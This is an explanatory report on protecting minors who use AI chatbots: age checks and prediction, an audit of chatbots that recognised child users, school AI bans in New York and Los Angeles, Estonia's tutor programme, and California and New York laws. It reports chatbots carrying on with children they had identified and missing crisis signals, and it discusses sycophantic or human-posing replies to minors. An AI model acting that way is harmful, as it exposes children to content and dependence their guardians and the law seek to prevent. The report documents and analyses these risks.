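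Google replied that the test used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that parents can turn Search off (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). A parent may reasonably not want to block a child's search engine to remove its AI answers. The accounts in this test were already registered to children, so a better age check wouldn't have helped.

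Adding protections to an adult model isn't necessarily a bad approach; it depends on how the chatbot responds. OpenAI also did this with ChatGPT for Teens, and its refusals of sexual role-play held up in testing. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini with Teen Protections* found that Gemini clearly told teenagers it was a computer and not a friend, and responded well to obviously worrying messages. It did worse with subtle ones and in long conversations, and it treated all teenagers alike. For younger children, the institute's *Gemini Under 13* advises parents to allow Gemini only in moderation and "always with direct supervision".

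### How companies find out a user's age

The simplest method is to ask users for their birth date, then refuse them an account or give them a version suited to their age. This costs almost nothing and reveals little about the user, but it stops only children who answer honestly or don't know which birth year would let them in. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers opened ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI never asked them to prove the ages they gave.

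OpenAI uses age prediction to find minors who gave an adult's birth date. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software that uses the account's age, the hours its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general conversation topics. Someone who asks about algebra homework every weekday at 4 pm is more likely to be 15 than someone who asks about mortgage rates during office hours, though a 15-year-old might also use a parent's account.

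If ChatGPT's software estimates that a user may be under 18, it switches the account to the teenage version and emails the user. The account stays open, and an adult can get the full version back by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.

Companies that check age from a selfie alone use facial age estimation. Developers train this software on photos of people of known age, and it then estimates the age of a new face without identifying the person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2024 that the better algorithms were wrong by about three years on average when tested on visa photos. That is accurate enough to tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but a 17-year-old could easily pass as 20.

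Companies can reduce such mistakes by requiring an estimated age above the actual limit. A service for over-18s might accept a selfie only if the software estimates an age of at least 23, and ask everyone else for a document. Fewer 17-year-olds would then get through, but many 19-year-olds would have to show a document. A trial for the Australian government, which reported in 2025, found that age checks can work but that facial estimates are least reliable near the age limit, so services need a second method for users close to it.

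Identity documents give an exact birth date. Persona reads it and checks that the photo matches the user's selfie, so a teenager can't simply use a parent's driving licence. This is the most reliable way to check the age of someone who has a document, but it requires the most sensitive information.

A phone or app store could check a user's age once for all apps. The audit describes "age tokens", where users prove their age on their own device, which then sends each service only a label such as "under 13" or "over 18", so a chatbot company would never see the user's passport. But the label would be wrong if a child used a parent's phone, or if a 12-year-old's parent entered the wrong age when setting up the child's phone.

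Account linking relies on a parent instead. With Family Link, the parent manages the child's account and vouches for the child's age. In ChatGPT, the parent and teenager link their accounts through an email invitation, which shows that someone with another account accepted the role of parent, but not that they are the teenager's parent. Linking also doesn't identify teenagers who have registered as adults and never tell their parents about the account.

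### How often age prediction misses minors

OpenAI's system classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarized in March 2026. The report also said about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would give roughly 12 million of them the adult version. The figure came out because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic content. Its wellbeing advisory board reportedly opposed the plan unanimously, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

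The 12% figure would be more useful if OpenAI published how it was measured. If it covers all minors, including those who gave their real age, the software could be much worse at catching those who lied. Suppose three quarters of minors entered their true birth date and OpenAI put all of them in the teenage version. An overall miss rate of 12% would then mean the software missed nearly half of the remaining quarter.

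OpenAI also hasn't published the share of adults it wrongly treats as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in the teenage version and were unhappy about having to prove their age. Complaints like these aren't enough to estimate how often the error happens.

### Chatbots that recognized a child and carried on

The audit examined whether chatbots can work out a child's age from the conversation alone, and how they respond if they do. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran 1,050 automated chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. In 720 of them, the user was a simulated child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. Four of the five companies barred children under 13, and Google allowed them to use Gemini only with a parent's consent.

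Some messages stated the child's age, birthday or school grade. Others only hinted at the child's age, for example by asking for help with second-grade maths or mentioning *Peppa Pig*. The researchers matched the spelling to the age, so the five-year-old wrote "i lik pepa pig". After each message, they asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. They ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot would still respond.

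| What the chatbot had to go on | Recognized the user as under 13 |
|---|---|
| One message stating the age | 93% |
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in the same chat | 42% |
| Hints followed by stated ages in the same chat | 99% |

No chatbot blocked a child, even just after estimating that the user was under 13. In two of the 720 chats, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around but didn't mention a parent's permission. In one chat, a user gave a birthday that made them five. ChatGPT acknowledged that age, then estimated 16 in its next reply.

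The average for six hints combines very different results by age. The chatbots recognized the five-year-old in 10 of 15 chats but the 11-year-old in only one of 15. Bad spelling and mentions of cartoons are fairly good signs of a small child. An 11-year-old writes much more like a teenager and, I suspect, is much more likely than a five-year-old to use a chatbot alone.

The researchers call the lack of action "willful ignorance". Whatever the reason for it, the company chose not to use information it already had. American privacy law gives companies one reason, because they need a parent's consent if they know they are collecting a young child's data. A simpler explanation is that the model writing the replies isn't connected to the software that controls access, so a chatbot can estimate a user's age well without anything happening as a result.

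The researchers wrote the messages themselves because no collection of real children's chats was available, so the 42% may not hold for real children. They also ran the chats without accounts, which OpenAI's age prediction relies on, so they couldn't test whether ChatGPT would have moved a signed-in child to a safer version.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this in September 2026. Its testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT outright that they were 13.

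ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13 in some replies, but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version or asked for proof of age. The Institute warns that a parent who sees a reply written for a 13-year-old may wrongly assume that the protections are on.

A week is a long time to leave a user who says "I'm 13" on the adult version, and the software doesn't need a month of behavioural data to recognise that statement. The accounts were new, though, and OpenAI uses an account's history as a signal, so the software might have identified them as minors after a month or two. We also can't tell from a handful of accounts how often it misses real teenagers.

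### When unsure, treat the user as a minor

The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version whenever it wasn't confident about someone's age. How much this protects minors depends on how confident the company has to be before it treats someone as an adult.

Age prediction software typically gives each account a probability of belonging to a minor, and the company chooses a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more minors but also restricts more adults. Take an invented service with 10,000 accounts, of which 1,500 belong to minors and 8,500 to adults:

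| Policy | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of minors, misjudge 5% of adults | 150 | 425 | 24% |
| Catch 98% of minors, misjudge 20% of adults | 30 | 1,700 | 54% |
| Restrict everyone who hasn't proved their age | 0 | 8,500, until they prove it | 85% |

Moving from the first policy to the second protects 120 more minors and restricts 1,275 more adults, or about 11 adults for each extra minor. The rule "when unsure, treat as a minor" makes sense if leaving one minor with the adult version is worse than wrongly restricting about 11 adults.

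Whether it is worse depends on the restriction. An adult whom OpenAI puts in the teenage version loses things like romantic role-play and graphic violence, but can still use ChatGPT for work and can regain full access by verifying their age with a selfie. Restricting 11 adults in this way seems justified if it keeps a 13-year-old out of sexual role-play. If the service instead closed every suspected minor's account, those 11 adults would lose all access, possibly in the middle of a job application.

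The same software would be much harder to justify on a service that few teenagers use. If only 100 of the 10,000 accounts belonged to minors, the second policy would catch 98 of them and restrict 1,980 adults, about 20 for every minor it caught.

For ChatGPT, the Youth AI Safety Institute recommends the strictest policy in the table, which treats every user as underage until they are verified as an adult. The institute also wants minors kept off ChatGPT for now, so together the two recommendations would shut out every adult who can't or won't prove their age. The policy is much easier to defend if unverified users get the restricted version instead.

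### Privacy, exclusion and free speech

Age prediction requires a company to analyse the behaviour of all its users, most of them adults, to find the minors. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and many would rather not have software analyse those chats for signs of their age. OpenAI lets eligible users opt out by verifying their age, but they must give Persona a selfie or an identity document, which people worried about privacy may find even more objectionable.

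OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" when they conflict. It also limits what it collects. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. That is much better than storing passports indefinitely, but it still relies on two companies keeping their promises. The records up for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy included risk scores for flagged users, which is a good reason to delete age-check data once it is no longer needed. Age tokens would reduce the risk further by keeping documents away from chatbot companies.

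Some adults can't easily pass an age check because they have no accepted document or because the software may misjudge their face. NIST found that errors were usually larger for women's faces. OpenAI accepts a document from people who can't take a selfie, but someone who can provide neither can't verify their age. According to its help page, verification also isn't available on every account. These problems matter much less if people who fail the check can still use a restricted chatbot that does most things.

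A rule that required parents and teenagers to link accounts would also deny access to a 16-year-old whose parents refuse, or who can't safely ask them.

The free-speech objection to age checks is that adults shouldn't have to identify themselves to read or discuss something legal. Someone with questions about sexuality or an abusive partner may not ask them if they must first show a passport, even if the company promises never to link their identity to their questions. Broad filters could also block teenagers' questions about contraception.

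Companies can meet much of this objection by restricting fewer things. A chatbot can answer questions about contraception at any age while refusing sexual role-play to anyone who hasn't shown that they are an adult. People with urgent health questions then don't have to prove their age. Adults who want the role-play still have to give up some privacy, since no age check avoids that completely.

A company could also act on what users already tell it, which requires no new data. If someone types that they are 13, the company could immediately switch the account to the restricted version and let an adult reverse the change with a selfie check. This would sometimes restrict adults by mistake, such as a novelist trying out dialogue or a teacher testing a worksheet, but they would lose very little by waiting for the check.

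## School systems: bans in New York and Los Angeles, a national programme in Estonia

A school district can block a chatbot on its own devices even if the company that makes it accepts 13-year-olds. In September 2026, the two largest American districts restricted most generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. New York City barred it for students through grade 8, and Los Angeles blocked it on district devices for students of every age. In January, by contrast, Estonia had begun giving students in grades 10 and 11 a chatbot that asks questions before it helps. None of the three controls what students do on their own phones at home, which is the most common objection to the bans.

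### The short-lived bans of 2022 and 2023

Los Angeles first banned ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after its release, and New York blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 David Banks, the head of New York's schools, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy too.

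Los Angeles later let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools. They first had to take a lesson in digital citizenship and review the district's rules on responsible use, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

New York did not publish draft guidance until March 2026. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk with a "traffic light" system (New York City Public Schools, 2026). It recommended AI for tasks such as brainstorming and scheduling, and prohibited it for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour. Almost all student use fell under the yellow light, which left the decision to individual teachers, so two 12-year-olds in the same school could have had different defaults.

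Parents objected strongly. In June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer.

### What New York closed and what it left open

The replacement policy lasts for the 2026–27 school year. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of all students, from classes for two-year-olds up to grade 8, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). They may not use any software that gives students access to generative AI. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade.

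The district's main reasons concern child development. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* argues that generative AI can interfere with the human contact and hands-on learning young children need, and makes it easier for students to skip thinking they should do themselves. The note also mentions inaccurate and biased answers.

The policy doesn't apply to assistive technology in a disabled student's individual plan, and students learning English keep the tools they need. Some translation and read-aloud software now uses generative AI, so without these exceptions the ban could stop some students from reading their worksheets.

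Ordinary practice software is still allowed, so a middle school could use Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The Tennessee trial gives little reason to expect that going without Khanmigo would lower maths scores. New York's separate screen-time policy could be a bigger obstacle. It recommends at most 45 minutes a day of individual screen use in grades 6 to 8, and one of the Tennessee practice sessions could take up most of that.

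All high-school students get two 45-minute lessons on AI, and some career courses can use AI tools with a teacher supervising. High schools can also apply to join one of five pilots:

| Tool | What students use it for | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step maths coaching | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
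| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos the teacher chose | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Specific assignments, and checking AI answers for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | A semester-long project on a community problem | One class period a week |

The pilots can include at most 50,000 students, roughly one in six of the city's high-schoolers. Most of the others are not allowed to use generative AI in ordinary lessons either.

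City officials say pilot students will work "under the direct supervision of a trained educator". But the district also says the tools let a teacher work with one small group while other students work independently with the AI. During that time, the teacher isn't supervising the other students' exchanges with the software. The pilots are therefore closer to a restricted default with an adult in the room than to the British trial in which tutors approved every message.

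Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide which students move up a grade.

### Los Angeles blocks AI in every grade

Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium later the same day, 2 September, covering an estimated 378,000 students. On district Chromebooks, the web filter Lightspeed blocks every site or app it categorizes as an AI tool, and a similar tool does the same on tablets, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. The block also works on students' own devices, but only while they are signed in to a district profile.

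The district says it is pausing access while it reviews how students should use AI and what safeguards they need. Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district would adapt its rules as needed.

The decision surprised even school board members, who heard about it at the first meeting of the committee they had created to recommend an AI policy. Members of Schools Beyond Screens, a parent group, had come to demand a moratorium and had to rewrite their speeches to thank the district. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, largely agreed with the decision but didn't expect "a pause for forever". Her committee is due to make its recommendations by the end of the school year.

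The Los Angeles policy is stricter than New York's for a 17-year-old but changes less for a 10-year-old, because the district's earlier rules hadn't given children under 13 access to AI tools. The policy mainly ended teenagers' use of district-approved tools.

### Google Search makes a ban hard to enforce

Blocking a chatbot's website is much easier than removing AI from everything else on a student's laptop. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), the Stanford education professor Victor Lee points out that some predictive text and graphics tools now include generative AI. He expects odd cases that the policies didn't anticipate. New York plans to turn off the AI features in 38 products it had already approved and drop any product whose AI can't be disabled, according to *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (Ross, 2026).

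Google Search is the hardest case because it displays an AI summary above the ordinary results. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the summary, but that instruction has little effect once they have read it. Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments in a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute. At that time, no parent, student or school administrator could turn those features off, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

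In August 2026 Google switched on its Gemini chatbot by default for many school students. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* described the Gemini features in its classroom software as on for users of all ages, unless a school had already turned them off for under-18s.

After complaints from parents and teachers, Google reversed this default on 3 November, keeping Gemini off for school students until an administrator turned it on. But Google applied the same rule to Search and tied the two together, so a school that refused the AI tools would also lose Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026).

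Google said that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms. The new default gives administrators a choice, but they can't choose Search without AI, which many of them want. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools" (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI*).

Los Angeles kept Search another way, reportedly by using a third-party app to block Google's AI summaries (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). A parent campaigner said in PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) that the district made no formal announcement and that the change surprised parents and students.

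### Estonia trains teachers first

Estonia designed its programme, AI Leap, for students who were already using chatbots. Between 64% and 90% of them used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. The organizers wanted to give students something better for learning than a chatbot that simply produces the answer.

In February 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply Estonian schools with ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, starting with grades 10 and 11 that September (OpenAI, 2025). Teachers got access first, through free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. They also received training and met in groups at their schools to compare what worked in lessons. Students had to wait until late January 2026, partly because schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in formal teaching until parliament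 changed the law in December.

The pilot year included about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. The education ministry and private partners equally funded its €4 million budget. School principals run the programme locally, and regional managers organize seminars for teachers from different schools (Euronews, 2026).

The students' app is a guided tutor that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built from ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how it should behave, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. The developers test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it doesn't meet them.

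It also has two protections that the Estonians insisted on. OpenAI can't train its models on students' conversations, whereas teenagers using ChatGPT at home have to opt out. The app is meant to recognize warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. ChatGPT for Teens missed crisis referrals in tests, which is a good reason for someone outside the programme to check how well this works.

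Laura Kalda, the Estonian programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that "we don't control the answers" the AI app gives, and that students learn to check them (the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*).

### Fewer than one in five students used the app weekly

By March 2026, about two months after the launch, 7,700 students, or about 39% of those eligible, had activated accounts. Just under half of them used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five eligible students. A larger share of teachers, 71%, had activated their premium accounts.

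Two months is a short time, and the organizers say they aren't trying to increase use for its own sake. But low use was also a problem in Tennessee, where many students didn't want Khanmigo's questions. Estonian students who get tired of being questioned can also switch to ordinary ChatGPT on their phones, which Khanmigo's scheduled sessions mostly prevented. About 900 students who tried the app in autumn 2025 responded well to being asked questions, but the students who hadn't opened an account by March may feel differently.

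These figures measure use, not learning. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomized trial that combines chat logs with standardized tests and measures of motivation and persistence. Its findings were due later in 2026. Because OpenAI is involved in both the app and the trial, it is important that the researchers publish their full methods. Offering the app to every school at once was fair to students, but it makes it harder to find a comparison group that never had access.

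The programme is growing before those findings can guide it. The original plan was to add vocational schools and new grade 10 students in 2026, bringing in another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers, according to *Estonia* (2025) from Eurydice, the European Commission's network on education policy. In November 2026, Eurydice announced that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026–27 school year. The 38,000 figure is a target from before the launch, and students started five months later than that plan scheduled.

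The organizers are much more cautious about younger children. Kalda said they were waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, because they didn't expect children that age to have the necessary critical thinking skills yet. So Estonia and New York have the same default for an eight-year-old at school, and their disagreement is about 16-year-olds.

### Do bans push AI use into the home?

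| | Default at school | AI for homework | Ordinary chatbots on a student's own phone at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, through grade 8 | Closed | None provided | Not controlled |
| New York, grades 9–12 | Closed for most, restricted in pilots | Little or none provided | Not controlled |
| Los Angeles, all grades | Closed on district devices | Blocked on district devices | Not controlled |
| Estonia, grades 10–11 | Restricted, through a guided tutor | Guided tutor available | Not controlled |

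Critics of school bans often point to the last column. Brookings' *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?* noted that students could still reach chatbots from home or on other networks under the early ChatGPT bans, and Ross makes the same argument about the new ones. It would be perverse if a ban left students using AI only where teachers couldn't see it.

The bans don't cover AI use at home. Los Angeles officials acknowledge that they can't stop students from doing schoolwork with AI on personal devices. Neither Brookings nor Ross measures whether bans make students use AI more at home.

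Suppose a 16-year-old uses an approved tutor for 20 minutes a week in class and ChatGPT for two hours a week at home. A ban removes the 20 minutes but may leave her home use unchanged, in which case all her remaining use is unsupervised. She is worse off only if the classroom sessions were teaching her something, such as how to use ChatGPT at home without copying from it. The trials in Turkey and Tennessee were designed to measure test scores, so they can't show whether supervised practice teaches this.

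National surveys hint that school rules have little influence on home use. Los Angeles already barred children under 13 from using AI tools before the ban, but most of the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey had tried a chatbot. A proper test would follow home use in Los Angeles and in a similar district without a ban, starting before the ban took effect. Los Angeles can't get this information from its own filter, which tracks use on district devices.

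The ban could still reduce home use for students whose family's only computer is a district Chromebook, since the filter presumably works at home too. Those students would have fewer chances to copy answers than classmates with their own laptops, but also less help when they are stuck.

### The case for waiting for proof

Supporters of the bans reply that a school is responsible for what happens in class, even if it can't control what students do in the evening. A 12-year-old who copies her homework from ChatGPT still has to work out fractions at school the next morning, where the teacher can see that she's stuck. New York State also bans students from using cellphones in school (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026), which makes the AI ban harder to get round during lessons.

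They also argue that companies should have to show a benefit before schools adopt their products. Anya Meksin of Schools Beyond Screens told LAist that the district should start from "the foundational question" of what these tools contribute to education. The Turkish trial supports her position, because even the guided tutor did no better than books and notes.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for AI restrictions, told Klein that bans can also push companies to remove the worst features. Google did switch its school default to off within months of the backlash, but its condition about Search shows how much power a dominant supplier still has.

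Some campaigners want the bans to go further. Chicago school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Fairplay, the campaign group that published *Welcoming LA Schools’ Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026), wants five years. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that the city should restrict high-school students more, because teenagers are vulnerable and people use chatbots as free therapy. That danger is real, but a school ban would do little to reduce it, because a 15-year-old is much more likely to confide in a chatbot alone at night than during 15 minutes of Quill in an English lesson.

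Others object to New York's approach. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, wanted the district to demand safeguards from its suppliers so that teachers wouldn't have to work out afterwards whether a product fits the policy. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University sees good reasons for switching off student-facing AI but would prefer individual schools or communities to decide, since families in a large district want different things.

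The biggest weakness in waiting for proof is that a ban produces no evidence. Los Angeles has blocked the tools for all its students, so it can't learn from how they use them at school this year. New York will at least have evidence from its pilots. Edia's 20 minutes a week would add up to 12 hours over a 36-week year, slightly more than the Tennessee students practised in the year their scores rose. A small gain is therefore plausible, but the city will need a good comparison to detect it.

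So far, New York has promised only a "limited evaluation plan". Its software approval process checks privacy and security, but not whether students learn from a product. A coalition of parents, teachers, students and others will report on future policy in April 2027, before the school year ends. Because schools must apply for the pilots, the classes that take part may have unusually keen teachers, which could explain better results instead of the AI. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare those chosen with the rest. This would be a randomized trial, and it would cost little more than the tests.

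## State laws on chatbot features: California and New York

Unlike a school ban, a state law can change the chatbot on a teenager's own phone. California and New York both restrict what chatbots can do with minors instead of banning minors from using them. California's main rules start in July 2027. New York's start on 1 January 2027 and go further, but their broad wording could create problems for an AI maths tutor that tells a student "I'm proud of you".

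### California's first attempt and a veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as a chatbot that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can fit that definition even though OpenAI didn't build it for companionship.

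Under SB 243, companies must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it also has to:

- tell the user that they are chatting with AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

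These protections are modest. A 14-year-old who starts chatting at 10 pm might not see the first reminder until 1 am, and a text-only romance with the chatbot could fall outside both limits on sexual content.

Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill that year, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, encouraging crime, having sexual conversations, or providing therapy without a professional's supervision. The ban would also have covered chatbots foreseeably capable of excessive sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy or safety, or of putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards.

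The main difficulty was the word "capable". An LLM's replies vary, so no company can show that its chatbot will never encourage a teenager to skip meals. Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that ordinary weight-loss tips might count as encouragement if the user had an eating disorder they hadn't mentioned.

Newsom accepted much of this argument. He wrote that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely. He also promised to work on another bill in 2026.

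### Adam's Law

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a similar bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two organisations then proposed competing ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age checks, prevent simulated romance with minors and ban advertising targeted at children.

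California's legislature later passed SB 1119, which covers many of the same issues, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), OpenAI presents it as building on the company's earlier work, including the ballot measure. Late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report that Gizmodo cited. Sam Altman had tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed, but it's unclear whether that affected the amendments.

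The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets four defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total chatting time is at most two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are. Parents rarely link accounts on other services, so most California teenagers will probably keep the two-hour limit. The limit applies to homework as well as companionship, so a 17-year-old working on a long history project could run out of time. It also applies to each company separately, so a teenager who uses up two hours on ChatGPT can switch to Gemini.

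As an exception, a company can leave memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls to stop long-term memory from weakening its safety measures. OpenAI had argued for keeping "responsible uses" of memory, since it helps students continue projects and may help the software notice worrying patterns.

The law also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging a child from taking breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and using praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context".

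Under the final text of California's law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) had reported a stricter rule, under which companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected such a threat. A separate section of the law requires the company to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats.

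Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but a claim for emotional harm must involve serious distress. Companies must also pay for independent safety audits, the first by 2029, although companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including Character.AI, are exempt until 2032.

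SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special protections for them, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July 2027. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout. Companies are unlikely to remove their break reminders during the gap, although the law apparently won't require them.

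### The twelve features New York bars

Since November 2025, a New York law has required AI companion companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts (WSHU, 2025). A new law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, leaves that law in place and covers far more products.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that communicates in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The law's term for such a system is "covered AI companion", but a product can meet the definition without offering companionship. ChatGPT, Gemini and Khanmigo appear to qualify. Cognitive Tutor doesn't, because people wrote its hints in advance.

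A company may not provide a minor with a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. Suggests that it is human or alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character.
2. States or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. Presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them.
4. Engages in flattery or sycophancy.
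5. Asks or comments about the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt.
6. Uses health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.
7. Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings.
8. Simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations.
9. Endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
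10. Encourages the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help.
11. Puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.
12. Produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

New York's law applies if a feature does one of these things "at any point" in an interaction, so a single reply could be a violation. California's "reasonable measures" standard is easier to meet, because a company that has tested its chatbot carefully can still defend itself after a bad reply. In New York, the same company would have to rely on the attorney general not to pursue occasional mistakes.

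### Age checks, exemptions and penalties

A company can offer the barred features only to users it has established are adults, and a birth date typed at sign-up isn't enough. It has to provide at least two ways of proving age, including one that doesn't rely on a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the information it collected for the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

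*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reported that companies must verify users' ages, but a company that removes all twelve features for everybody doesn't need to. If a company keeps any of them, an adult in New York who hasn't proved their age should get the same restricted version as a 14-year-old.

The law exempts only customer-service tools, tools for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and systems that businesses use internally. Customer-service and assistance tools qualify only if they can't respond on other topics. The law doesn't mention tutoring or schools.

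New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each reply counts separately, a chatbot that flatters 1,000 students once each could cost its owner $25 million. In California, negligently doing the same to 1,000 children would cost at most $5 million. California's law lets families sue, but New York's doesn't give them their own right to do so.

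### How the laws apply to three products

When a student in New York State solves an equation, an AI maths tutor might reply, "Great work! I'm proud of you." Flattery ordinarily means insincere or excessive praise, so "Great work" is probably fine after a correct answer. But New York's law doesn't define flattery, and a cautious company might remove the compliment. "I'm proud of you" is harder to defend because it suggests a human emotion.

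A tutor that introduces itself as the student's tutor arguably claims a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, which may be a bigger problem than its praise. A company could argue that a maths tutor provides "technical assistance", but the tutor would still have to be "unable" to discuss anything else. Developers told GPT Tutor in Turkey to refuse other topics, but a model can fail to follow such an instruction. New York City's high-school pilots have the same problem. The law takes effect halfway through the school year, and tools such as Edia's maths coaching will have to comply if they fit the definition.

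A homework chatbot that remembers past conversations would also have to change. It clearly couldn't bring up a student's anxiety or their parents' divorce the next day. It's less clear whether it could remember that the student keeps confusing slope with intercept, since the law doesn't define a "personal" matter. A student with dyslexia might have to mention it again in every session, because it is arguably health information.

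The memory rule could also make chatbots less safe. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and writes something ambiguous on Thursday, the chatbot should take Monday's message into account. California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's rule has no such exception. A company might be able to keep using old messages in separate monitoring software, though the text is unclear on that too.

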